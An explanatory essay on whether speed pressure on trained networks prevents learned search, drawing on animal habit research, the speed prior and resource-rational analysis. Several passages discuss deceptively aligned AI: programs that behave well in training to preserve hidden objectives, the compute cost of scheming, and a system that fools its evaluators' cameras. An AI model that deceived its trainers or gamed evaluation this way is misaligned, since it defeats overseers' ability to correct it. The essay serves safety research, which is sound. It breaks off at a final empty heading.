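# What human and animal minds show about whether limited computation prevents goal-directed search

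## The question and the ideas it rests on

People and other animals control what they do partly by habit and partly by planning, and a driver can do both on a single trip to work. On most mornings the driver takes the usual turns with little thought. When roadworks close a street, the driver slows down, thinks of two or three other ways to the office, guesses how long each will take at that hour and picks one. Scientific American's *Should Habits or Goals Direct Your Life?* uses much the same case to illustrate how even a long series of turns can run on habit until something unexpected happens. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022) retell a case in which habit runs even though the person already knows the usual route is closed, as the driver did not. A professor, perhaps absorbed in a research problem, walks up to the doorway he has used for years, although he knows that it recently closed for renovations,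 and turns towards another door only when he gets there.

Planning takes more time and attention than habit, and the brain needs energy to do it. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and biology have studied when minds with limited computation plan and when they use methods that need less computation. Some people who work on AI safety ask a related question about trained AI systems, which is whether pressure to use less computation would keep a system from learning to plan towards goals of its own. Human and animal minds are relevant to this question because they can plan and they arose under similar pressure.

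*Search*, or planning, means choosing by generating possible actions or sequences of actions, predicting their results and comparing those results with a goal. The driver at the barrier searches, but over only a handful of routes. A *heuristic*, such as "follow the diversion signs", is a rule that takes little computation and gives a good enough answer in the situations it suits, without comparing all the options. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because the person or animal has repeated it there, regardless of how much they now value its outcome. A *goal-directed action* depends on knowing what the action brings about and on currently wanting that result.

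These categories don't divide as neatly as the definitions suggest. A heuristic can serve a goal and need not be a habit, as when someone follows diversion signs for the first time to get to work. An action can also be goal-directed but involve hardly any search. A rat that presses a lever because it wants the food has to connect one action with one result, which takes much less search than comparing routes across a city. Skill is another category, and Du (2022) gives the usual distinction between skill and habit. Driving the same way to work each morning is a habit, and driving the car is a skill.

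### Telling habit from goal-directed action

A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks the same as a rat that presses it to get food. Experimenters tell them apart with *outcome devaluation*, which Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, call the gold-standard paradigm. They train the rat to press for a particular food, then make that food worthless to it by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They then give the rat the lever again and count the presses. A rat that pressed because it wanted the food should now press less, while a rat whose response is triggered by the sight of the lever should keep pressing.

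The test depends on the experimenters delivering no food during this last stage. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) point out in *Hierarchical Action Control* that even a heavily trained animal soon stops pressing when each press brings food it no longer wants, because the food then acts as a punishment. That would show only that the rat can learn something new. When the food is withheld, an immediate drop in pressing has to come from combining two things the rat already knows, that this lever gives this food and that the food is now bad. For an action to count as goal-directed, Balleine and Dezfouli also require that it change when its causal link to the outcome changes, for example when the food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses.

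Passing the test is stronger evidence of goal-directed control than failing it is of habit. Experimenters usually diagnose a habit when the devalued group and a control group press at similar rates, so the diagnosis rests on the absence of a difference. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may also fail because it is confused, forgetful, or unable to connect what it believes about the outcome with what it wants. Similarly, Rafei and colleagues note that habit-like responding in people can increase either because the trained association has grown stronger or because goal-directed control has weakened.

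The devaluation can also fail. Volunteers who have eaten their fill of a snack may keep pressing a key for it because they plan to eat it later or are bored, and the test then counts deliberate behaviour as habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, replaced the food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Far fewer people appeared to act out of habit than in earlier studies with food, and habit-like responding was more common where the devaluation had worked less well. Claims about how much human behaviour is habitual therefore need care when the only evidence is that people kept responding after the devaluation.

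Psychologists often extend the contrast from action to thought. Daniel Kahneman popularised the labels System 1, for thinking that is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, such as recognising a face, and System 2, for thinking that is slow, deliberate and tiring, such as splitting a restaurant bill among people who ate different things. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward, has a similar pair. Model-free control picks the action with the best stored estimate of future reward, while model-based control uses a form of tree search to predict where actions would lead. Researchers commonly match model-free control with habit and model-based control with goal-directed action. But the two processes may work together. In Balleine and Dezfouli's own account, a habit-like process proposes an action, and an evaluation of its outcome then determines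 whether it is carried out.

### Search inside a trained network

Training, rather than a programmer, produces the algorithm that a neural network runs. Engineers choose an architecture with many adjustable numbers and a score for how well the network does its task. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, then changes the numbers in small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. Each setting of the numbers is a different algorithm, and training moves among them until it reaches one that scores well. The score alone doesn't determine how that algorithm works, since a network might do well by applying many stored rules or by working out the consequences of its options each time.

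*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. The procedure that trains a network is also an optimizer, called the *base optimizer*. If the network it produces is itself an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta").

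The safety worry is that the inner objective can differ from the one the engineers trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and either objective would produce the same behavior in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, a system that seeks red things will competently find its way to a red object instead of a door.

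Whether training produces search at all should depend on the task. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so a network has no need to search. For harder cases Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let P be the total selection that training can apply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let N be the number of different situations, each needing its own policy. Let x be the amount of search the network does for itself in a situation, and f(x) the selection that training must spend to build a network capable of it. Each situation then gets

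(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favour whatever x makes this largest. The part that training contributes has to stretch over all N situations. The network's own search does not, since it happens only in the situation at hand.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a network that can do 20 bits of search uses 400 of them. With two situations, stored rules alone provide 500 bits for each situation, while the searching network provides 320. With a hundred situations, the searching network does better, providing 26 bits for each compared with 10 from stored rules alone. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One omission that matters here is that the model limits how much the network can compute but doesn't penalize the computation it does.

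A network that searches has to repeat the work every time it is used, whereas training can work out a stored rule once. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that a penalty on running time would lead training to precompute heuristics instead of leaving the search to the network. A penalty on description length, the number of bits needed to specify the algorithm, should favour search, because a general method for finding a path through a maze takes fewer bits to write down than every turn in one very long maze. They also offer a conjecture, which they label speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

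If this is right, developers could make search less likely by penalising computation, without having to look inside the network and recognise search. *Speed pressure* is any selection, training signal or price that favours systems that reach their outputs with less computation or in less time. Some speed pressure would apply to *inference compute*, the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. Some researchers also hope that speed pressure would work against models that merely pretend to share their developers' aims, since pretending takes extra steps.

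### What "speed" can mean

This leaves open which computational resource a system would be short of. Suppose an office has to add up 1,024 numbers. One clerk would do 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 clerks, each adds a pair, then 256 of them add the results in pairs, and so on, until the total is ready after ten rounds. The number of operations is still 1,023, but the *serial depth*, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another however much runs in parallel, has fallen from 1,023 to ten.

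Elapsed time depends on how quickly each clerk adds and how long the slips of paper take to cross the room, so slower clerks lengthen it without changing either count. Energy use depends mostly on the number of operations, the distance the slips travel, and what it takes to keep 512 clerks at their desks, including the idle ones. Keeping the clerks at their desks is a *fixed cost*, the cost of owning a computing system at all. The *marginal cost* is the extra cost of using the system for one more task, and it can be small even when the fixed cost is large.

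Different kinds of search need different amounts of these quantities. Comparing ten routes side by side takes more operations and energy than considering one, but it need not add much serial depth. Looking ten moves ahead in a game does add depth if the player works through the moves in order, because each predicted position depends on the one before. A limit on depth might therefore stop long lookahead but barely affect a wide, shallow comparison. Memory makes such a limit less restrictive. Hubinger and colleagues note that a network that can store intermediate results and return to them effectively has more time to compute, and they expect this to favour mesa-optimizers.

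### The speed prior

The best-known formal version of a preference for speed originated outside AI safety, in algorithmic information theory, which studies how short or how fast a program that produces a given string of data can be. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber asked which computable universe an observer should expect to live in. Earlier work had favoured universes with short programs, however long those programs took to run. Schmidhuber proposed taking running time into account as well, by making the total probability of everything that the most efficient method cannot compute within time t inversely proportional to t.

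That method runs all possible programs in phases, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. The *speed prior* of a string x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · S_i(x), summed over phases i = 1, 2, 3, …

where S_i(x) adds up 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x in phase i. Schmidhuber also gives a version with coins, which is easier to follow. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and call the number of tosses i. The program may run for 2^i steps. Whenever it asks for another bit of its own code, a further toss supplies the bit and the allowance halves. Before any halving, the chance of an allowance of at least 1,024 steps is 1 in 512, and of at least 2,048 steps 1 in 1,024, so twice the computation time is half as likely. Taken together, the rules give a program of l bits that needs T steps a weight roughly proportional to 1/(4^l × T). One more bit of code counts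 against a program as heavily as a fourfold increase in running time, so even the original speed prior is in good part a preference for short programs.

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) presented the idea as a new measure of simplicity for making predictions. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) later proved bounds on how well a variant predicts. Although their variant favors fast computation, it takes doubly exponential time to compute, which is a reason to treat any practical version as an approximation.

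Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, use the name more broadly for any weighting over possible algorithms that favours faster ones. They measure speed either in steps, as an average or a worst case over inputs, or by the size or depth of a circuit of simple logic gates. Circuit size is the number of gates and corresponds to total operations. Circuit depth is the length of the longest chain of gates and corresponds to serial depth. A weighting based on steps needs a separate term for program length, because infinitely many programs can share a running time, whereas only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates.

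These versions can favour quite different algorithms. For example, a table of about a million memorised answers is an enormous circuit because every answer needs its own place, but twenty two-way choices in a row are enough to find any entry. A strong penalty on depth can therefore allow such a table, while a penalty on size counts heavily against it. Anyone who predicts that speed pressure will remove search has to specify which kind of speed they mean.

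### Brains as a test case

Animals face several of these pressures at once. An animal that decides slowly can miss a meal or be killed, and an hour of deliberation has an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best other use of the same time or mental capacity. Yet a process that uses a lot of time or computation can still be worth running. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from one more piece of thinking, minus the value of the resources that thinking uses. A mind is *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of limited computation, counting both the quality of the result and the resources used to reach it. Such a mind would plan at the closed road but not on the open one. It could also save effort by *compilation*, which turns the results of repeated deliberate reasoning into fast responses that no longer need that reasoning. Machine-learning researchers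 call this amortization.

Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer and the human brain as a mesa-optimizer. They describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while humans also run goal-directed optimization in their heads and can use it for ends that evolution did not select for, as when people decide not to have children. They do not expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny, and offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. But the comparison is in tension with their hypothesis about time penalties, because evolution also selected against waste when it produced human planners. If brains under heavy pressure to save time and energy still plan, what does that imply for trained AI systems?

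## Three readings of the biological evidence

Brains economise on computation and still plan. Readers who give more weight to the economising will expect a penalty on computation to keep search out of trained networks, while those who give more weight to the planning will expect the penalty to do little to prevent it. Readers who doubt that evolution resembles gradient descent will expect to learn little from brains. Each position combines premises from several authors, most of whom were writing about a slightly different topic, such as deception or sudden jumps in ability.

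### Penalising computation works against search

1. Minds that are short of time and energy rely on heuristics and habits wherever these do well enough. This premise comes from psychology and biology, not from the literature on AI.
2. Search uses computation every time it runs, whereas training can work out a heuristic once and store it. Hubinger and colleagues supply this step.
3. If two algorithms perform equally well, training under speed pressure tends to produce the one that computes less. An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), relies on this, as does Colognese (2022) in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*
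4. On the tasks that matter, training can find heuristics that do about as well as search. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) comes close to stating this, arguing that a demand for the fastest program would replace any search with the correct output of that search.

Therefore, speed pressure makes learned search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues put this forward as a hypothesis, without the evidence from psychology.

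People and rats can plan but also act from habit, which shows that a mind able to search doesn't always do so. But a person with a habit can usually still search, like the driver at the closed street. Habits are therefore better evidence that limited computation makes minds search less often than that it keeps them from learning to search. The safety worry is mainly about whether a system learns to search.

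Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, reaches a similar conclusion without any penalty. Vendrov argues that search uses computation and memory inefficiently, and that any advantage it has from a short description is small, because gradient descent works with a fixed amount of computation and doesn't select strongly for short programs. Vendrov also acknowledges that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings.

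A fixed compute budget creates a different pressure from a penalty on computation. In a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger notes that machine learning has traditionally put a hard cap on running time, because a model's size determines how long it can run. A network with 100 layers gains nothing by finishing in 60 unless it can use the other 40 to do the task better. Search therefore competes with other uses of the same layers, and whether search gets used depends on how much it improves the output.

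The speed + simplicity post gives the most detailed argument that speed pressure would help, though it is about deception. It compares three imaginary programs with the same search routine and knowledge of the world. Two are deceptive, meaning they have their own objective and behave well in training so that training won't change it.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out on each run |
|---|---|---|
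| Fast honest | A stand-in for the training objective | How to pursue the stand-in |
| Fast deceptive | The stand-in, an objective of its own and a test for whether training is over | Whether training is over, then how to pursue whichever objective applies |
| Simple deceptive | A very simple objective of its own | Why it should do well in training, what training rewards, and how to get it |

The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so penalising either length or running time favours the honest program. The simple deceptive program is harder to rule out. It may be shorter than the honest program because it doesn't store what training rewards, but it takes extra time to work this out on every run. Whether training favours it over the honest program depends on how heavily training penalises length relative to running time.

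Suppose, ignoring smaller differences, that the stand-in takes 50 bits to store and 200 steps to rediscover. If one bit counts as much as two steps, storage counts as 100 steps and the honest program has the lower total. If one bit counts as much as ten steps, storage counts as 500 steps and the deceptive program has the lower total. The post's author suspects that storing a fact usually adds less to the total than rediscovering it, because searching for it means considering several wrong candidates, but calls this a vague intuition.

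All three programs plan, so even if the argument is right, it predicts an honest planner rather than no planner. The post does make one claim about search itself, that it lets a program be shorter but makes it take longer to run. But its example, chess software, points to a mixture of search and stored heuristics. Programmers have kept finding better heuristics, which have reduced the computation needed for search without replacing search. An engine without a few years of these improvements needs exponentially more computing power to keep up.

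In the comments, one reader objected that the three programs treat search as a separate component that can take any goal, whereas gradient descent might never produce such a component. The author replied that a planner whose heuristics were intertwined with its goals would find it even harder to switch goals. The same reader described a system that guards diamonds, learns that its trainers judge it by camera, and fools the cameras. The author conceded that the argument doesn't cover this case, because the system has no second objective to hide.

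There is also a more basic reason why arguments about deception transfer poorly to search. Colognese defines misbehaviour as computation that contributes nothing to performance, so a penalty on computation can remove it without hurting performance. Search may well contribute to performance, and a penalty strong enough to remove useful search would also make the system worse at its task, which its developers would notice.

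Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) estimates how little computation deception might take. If a network performs up to 10,000 serial steps on each input and needs ten of them to conclude that it should play along with training, deception takes about 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith thinks this outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, which might save a millionth of the network's parameters, but adds that both effects could easily be too small to matter. He also compares the problem to human lying. An innocent person can recall the night of a murder, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent, which is harder under time pressure. People still deceive each other successfully despite the extra thinking.

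The kind of pressure on computation also matters. Colognese distinguishes a limit on the most computation a program may use on any input from a penalty on its average use. Under a limit of 100 steps, a program that needs only 20 for an easy input can use the other 80 for anything else, including plans its developers didn't want. Under a penalty on average use, using those 80 steps would count against it. Colognese suggests several ways to apply such a penalty, such as attaching output layers partway through a network and rewarding it for answering early. Developers already have a commercial reason to reduce average computation, since programs that compute less are cheaper to run.

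However, developers may not want a strong preference for speed. Taken to an extreme, it produces something like a lookup table that fails on anything new. Hubinger also points to *double descent*, a pattern in which performance on new data gets worse as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then improves again as it grows. Developers who chose the smallest network that fits would therefore get one at the worst point in this pattern. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* (2022), a review of this debate, replies that depth may be a better measure of speed than size, and that networks with quite different depths can perform equally well. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's talk, instead concludes that biasing models towards less computation would probably make them uncompetitive.

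### Brains plan despite the pressure

1. Brains keep a lot of memory close to where they compute, but they carry out serial steps slowly. They therefore strongly favour algorithms that look things up over algorithms that need long chains of steps. This is Hubinger's argument, which the review of the speed prior summarises.
2. People plan anyway. Hubinger and colleagues add that human survival on the savanna seems to have benefited from it.
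3. A system with memory can reason something out once and look up the conclusion afterwards, so a penalty on each run restricts its reasoning less than it appears to. Colognese and the author of the speed + simplicity post both accept that memory weakens speed pressure.
4. The speed pressure on trained networks is no harsher than the pressure on brains, in the respects that affect search. The argument needs this step, but none of these authors defends it.

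Therefore, speed pressure is weak protection against learned search.

Hubinger offered the comparison with brains as a point in favour of speed priors. If a speed-weighted process produced human minds, a similar process might produce AI systems with similar goals. The review answers that human values also depend on much other genetic and cultural information, which a speed prior wouldn't supply. Human brains are good evidence that a system under heavy speed pressure can still be very capable. But they are capable partly because they plan, so the comparison also counts against the hope that speed pressure would prevent search.

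To illustrate the premise about memory, suppose a system needs 1,000 steps to work out a useful conclusion and ten to look it up. Over 100 tasks, it spends 1,000 steps per task if it starts afresh each time, but an average of about 20 if it can store the conclusion after the first task. The speed + simplicity post goes further and says that if a network's memory lasts from one training episode to the next, all of training is in effect one long episode, and there may be no effective speed pressure. A commenter disagreed because developers could still limit thinking time per chess move or per predicted word. Such limits would restrict how fast the system can think, but not how much it can accumulate.

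Storing conclusions might also remove the planning that produced them. Carlsmith notes that once a stored conclusion such as "do well in training" produces good behaviour, gradient descent might fix it in place and discard the goals that led to it, leaving something closer to a habit than a plan. Some reasoning is also harder to store, such as checking whether now is a good time to act, because the answer keeps changing. The effect of memory on search therefore depends on whether the system keeps using the process that produced the stored answers.

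In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger also argues that speed pressure can itself favour search. The example is a set of tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". With only a few such tasks, a table of answers would be fastest. The table grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm needs about the same time for each, so with enough tasks the fastest solution is to learn, which means searching over possible models. Looking for the fastest algorithm is not the fastest way to search, so a network selected for speed could contain a search that favours whatever is easiest to find, with no guarantee that the result is fast or safe. This argument casts doubt on the conjecture, which Hubinger and colleagues had published earlier the same year, that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer.

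The commenter who expected speed pressure to replace search with its output was not persuaded. They argued that people use machine learning because they don't know enough to write good heuristics directly, and that a direct program would be faster if anyone could find it. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, arguing that there are so many such functions that stepping downhill is hard to beat. The commenter agreed that a lookup table wouldn't work, but still expected very good heuristics to win. The answer depends on how varied the tasks are, and the commenter's case looks stronger for a system with a narrow job than for one that has to handle any task its users give it.

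Even if speed pressure does make search less common, it may also affect which goals the remaining searchers pursue, so Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword". Working out how each action affects the training objective takes computation. Training can reduce this computation by giving the network a *proxy*, a goal that is easier to pursue and usually goes along with the real one. People care about food, pain and company, which tended to go along with survival and reproduction. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

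A proxy helps only if its connection to the training objective is fairly stable. If it is, a time penalty could favour a planner with a proxy goal that takes little computation to pursue, even over one that pursues the real objective and would otherwise perform better. For example, a penalty might halve the chance that training produces a searching network, from 40% to 20%, but double the chance that such a network has the wrong goal, from 30% to 60%. The chance of getting a searching network with the wrong goal would be 12% with or without the penalty. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example illustrates why less search doesn't by itself establish that a system is safer.

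This fits with the argument against deception better than it first appears. The honest program in the speed + simplicity post also pursues a stand-in for the training objective, and the post says that the stand-in may fail outside training and that this is still very worrying. Together, the two arguments imply that speed pressure would produce planners that don't hide their goals but pursue easily computed approximations of the goals their developers intended.

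### Evolution is a poor guide to training

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes the most forceful case against drawing lessons from evolution. The sharp left turn is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains while the methods for keeping it aligned stop working. Pope writes about jumps in capability, not speed pressure, so the last premise below extends the argument beyond its original subject.

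1. Human abilities took off when culture let people keep much of what earlier generations had learned. Before that, nearly all of it died with each generation. Pope states this.
2. AI development has no bottleneck of that kind. Pope states this too.
3. If people understand the mechanism behind an event in evolution, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, the event is no evidence about AI. This is Pope's general rule.
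4. Brains came to plan under cost pressure through mechanisms that are particular to biology and absent from gradient training. This is the extension.

Therefore, the fact that brains plan under cost pressure tells us nothing about whether trained networks will.

Pope supports the account of human history with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if people pass on only 1/10,000 of what they learn to the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does. Pope argues that no sane developer would give a system's inner learning process billions of times more optimization than the outer one and then delete the inner process's results.

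The essay illustrates the general rule with an imaginary carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode. Pope reasons similarly about goals, which bears on Hubinger and colleagues' example of people who decide not to have children. Pope argues that because people learn throughout their lives, ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than a single system that evolution trained in one environment and deployed in another.

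Hubinger and colleagues make a point that can be extended to speed pressure. Evolution doesn't set the connections in a brain directly. It selects DNA, which has to specify the brain in far less detail. This *information funnel* rewards compact designs such as search procedures, so it may be part of the reason brains plan. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly and has no such funnel. If the funnel was the deciding factor in brains, speed pressure could prevent search in networks even if it doesn't in animals.

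Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) because Pope's essay had won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Mowshowitz objects mainly to the general rule. He argues that being able to explain one development in human history is a weak reason never to cite evolution again, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since the mechanism in one case rarely applies exactly to another. Pope replied that the carmaker example describes two situations that look alike but have completely different causes, and that what happens in one should not change anyone's mind about the other.

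Both have a point, and Pope's rule is hardest to apply when the argument is extended to speed pressure. The rule applies only when people understand the mechanism, and nobody has an account of why brains plan that is as specific as Pope's account of culture. The information funnel is one possible explanation, and the variety of situations animals face is another. That variety does have a counterpart in AI, since developers train general-purpose systems on very varied tasks.

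Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on how brains arose. If a brain can plan with a certain number of cells and a certain amount of energy, then a planner can be that small and use that little energy. We can't infer from this how often gradient descent would find one, but it does count against the claim that a system under tight limits couldn't plan at all.

Pope also thinks that learning within a human lifetime is a much more informative comparison than evolution. If that is right, the fact that evolution produced planners would count for little. Evidence about whether planning fades or remains as a person practises a task for months would count for more, because in that case a learning process is adjusting an existing network in response to experience.

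### Where the readings part

The disagreement turns on five questions, most of which researchers can study directly:

- What does deliberation really cost? If most of the brain's energy goes on keeping it running, and hard thinking adds little, then the brain's energy bill is weak evidence that planning can survive a heavy charge on each use. Time may still be a serious cost where energy isn't.
- Does practice remove planning? Hopes for speed pressure look better if repeated experience leaves only stored responses behind, and worse if people and animals keep the ability to plan and return to it when something changes.
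- Does expertise replace search? A chess master might do well by recognising good moves without looking ahead, or by using that recognition to look ahead more efficiently. In the second case, training that supplies good heuristics could make search more worthwhile.
- How small can a planner be? If planning needs a large brain, tight limits on computation might exclude it. Convincing evidence of planning in an animal with a tiny one would make that much less likely.
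- Do biological costs have counterparts in training? Brains pay for tissue, energy, delay and missed opportunities. A network may have a fixed budget that it can use in full at no extra charge, or a price on every step, and findings about animals carry over only where the costs work in similar ways.

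## When thinking is worth its cost

In the classic theory of rational choice, people take the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. The theory leaves out the time and effort needed to work this out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented dozens of ways in which people's judgments and decisions depart from the theory. These departures may mean that people reason badly, or they may be good reasoning for a mind with limited time and capacity. Researchers pursuing the second idea have worked out in some detail when a mind should search and when it should settle for a method that takes less computation.

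### From Simon to bounded optimality

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) trace the idea to Herbert Simon. He argued in the 1950s that a rational way of deciding has to suit the limits of the mind as well as the environment, so it makes sense to take the first option that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. Someone who wants to win at least $5 from one of seven gambles might take the second because it always pays at least $5.50, without looking at the other five. But this doesn't settle how high to set the standard, and so how long to keep looking.

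The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each piece of thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks, an approach called *rational metareasoning*. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) compares it to Ronald Howard's earlier work on how much to pay for information, except that here the information comes from thinking. In Sezener's example, a chess player who is inclined to move a pawn could check that move further, examine a bishop move that looks almost as good, look for moves they haven't noticed, or save the time for later in the game. The value of computation, after subtracting the time and effort it takes, can be different for each of these options.

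Suppose someone can choose option A, which is worth 10, or option B, which is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. B is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the person takes A and gets 10. A person who first works out what B is worth takes B when it is worth 14 and A when it isn't, and gets 12 on average. Thinking therefore adds 2 on average, and is worth doing if the person values the time and effort it takes at less than 2. If all the amounts were ten times as large, that limit would be 20. But if the person already knows from experience that B is always worth about 9, more thinking is worth nothing because it can't change the choice.

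A mind that followed this rule would search when the stakes were high and it was unsure which option was best, and would otherwise answer without searching. The theory therefore predicts selective search. If thinking takes more time and effort, search is worthwhile less often, but it disappears only if the time and effort outweigh the benefit on every occasion.

Real thinking is also less reliable than in this example. If the person's conclusion about B is right only three times in four, B is worth 11.5 on average when it looks good, and thinking improves the decision by 0.75 on average instead of 2. Thoughts can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose B has two parts, each equally likely to be worth 6 or 2. Learning that one part is worth 6 raises B's expected total only to 10, which is no better than A, so learning about one part alone doesn't improve the decision. Learning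 about both parts improves it by 0.5 on average, because the total is 12 a quarter of the time, but someone who judged each thought only by its immediate benefit would never start.

Russell and Devika Subramanian later applied the idea to whole programs instead of individual thoughts. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a particular machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths point out that this standard, unlike perfect rationality, is attainable by definition, because it compares only programs the machine can run.

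### The resource-rational formula

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. In principle the best mind for a given brain is the one that leads to the best life overall, but nobody can calculate that, so they divide life into episodes and ask which procedure is best for a single decision:

h*(s₀, B, E) = argmax over h in H_B of { 𝔼[u(result) | s₀, h, E, B] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ) | s₀, h, E, B] }

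| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | A procedure for reaching one decision or judgment |
| B, E | The brain and its environment |
| H_B | All the procedures that this brain can carry out |
| s₀ | The starting point, made up of what the person has observed about the world and what they already believe |
| u(result) | How good the resulting decision, judgment or change of belief is for the person |
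| t_h | How long the procedure takes |
| ρ | The mental resources that the procedure uses or blocks during that time |
| λ | The opportunity cost of one unit of those resources for one unit of time |
| 𝔼 | The average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability |
| argmax | The procedure that makes the expression in braces largest |
| h* | The resource-rational procedure |

Suppose that, in the earlier example, working out what option B is worth occupies two units of mental capacity for three seconds, that λ is 0.25, and that the cost is the product of these numbers. The thinking then costs 1.5, which is less than the improvement of 2, so the person should do it. At a busier moment, when the same capacity could do twice as much good elsewhere, λ is 0.5 and the cost is 3, so the person should take option A without thinking further.

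Lieder and Griffiths use "heuristic" (h) for any procedure the brain can run, including a long search. They expect simple rules to be best for most decisions, but they say that someone who values advancing knowledge above everything else could be resource-rational in spending thousands of hours on astrophysics.

People don't have to solve the formula before each decision. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good procedures for most situations. Evolution and learning have only limited information about the environment, and giving a person a different procedure for every situation would take too many resources. A second version of the formula therefore selects the procedure that does best on average across the environments that fit the available information.

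Lieder and Griffiths also note that adaptation may not find the resource-rational procedure if many procedures do almost equally well. The same caution applies to the argument that training under speed pressure favours whichever of two equally good algorithms computes less, because a small saving in computation may have little influence on what training produces.

Several findings fit the prediction that people think more when more depends on it. When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they often pick each in proportion to how often it pays off, although always picking the better one would earn more. Lieder and Griffiths cite a calculation that this can be the best use of time. If acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining one outcome, a person earns most per hour by imagining a single outcome, acting on it and moving on to the next decision.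 Larger stakes justify imagining more outcomes, and in experiments people pick the better option more often as the payments increase. But when people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they tend to collect more evidence than would maximise their rate of reward.

### A bias that saves time

Lieder and Griffiths turn the formula into a method for working out how people think:

1. Describe the problem that the mind has to solve and its ideal solution.
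2. Propose which procedures the mind could use, what they cost and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Use the formula to find the procedure with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Where the predictions fail, revise the account of the problem or of the mind's limits, then repeat the process or stop.

They allow researchers to stop after reasonable attempts to describe the mind's limits accurately, even if people still behave quite differently from the model.

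An example is *anchoring*, the tendency for people's numerical estimates to stay too close to a number they already had in mind, even an irrelevant one. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, Lieder's summary of his doctoral dissertation, models estimation as a series of adjustments that starts from the anchor. At each step, the person considers a small random change and accepts or rejects it. After enough adjustments, the estimates reflect only what the person knows, not the anchor. But each adjustment takes time, so the best number of adjustments minimises the combined penalty for the remaining error and the time spent.

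A simplified version with invented numbers shows why some bias should remain. Suppose a person starts from an anchor that is 40 too high, halves the error with each adjustment, and loses 1 point for each unit of error remaining. The first four adjustments save 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If each adjustment takes time worth 4 points, the person should make three and accept an error of 5. If the time is worth 8 points, they should make only two and accept an error of 10. If the time is worth 4 points but each unit of error loses 2 points, a fourth adjustment becomes worthwhile and the error falls to 2.5.

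Lieder and his colleagues tested the corresponding predictions of the full model in two experiments. As predicted, anchoring increased with larger penalties for taking time and decreased with larger penalties for errors, whether the researchers supplied the anchor or participants came up with their own. In simulations, the model also reproduced the known effects of time pressure, mental load and alcohol. The experiments are stronger evidence than the simulations because they tested predictions the researchers had made beforehand. They support the claim that people economise on adjustments, but not that people always make exactly the right number.

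### How people search when each look takes time

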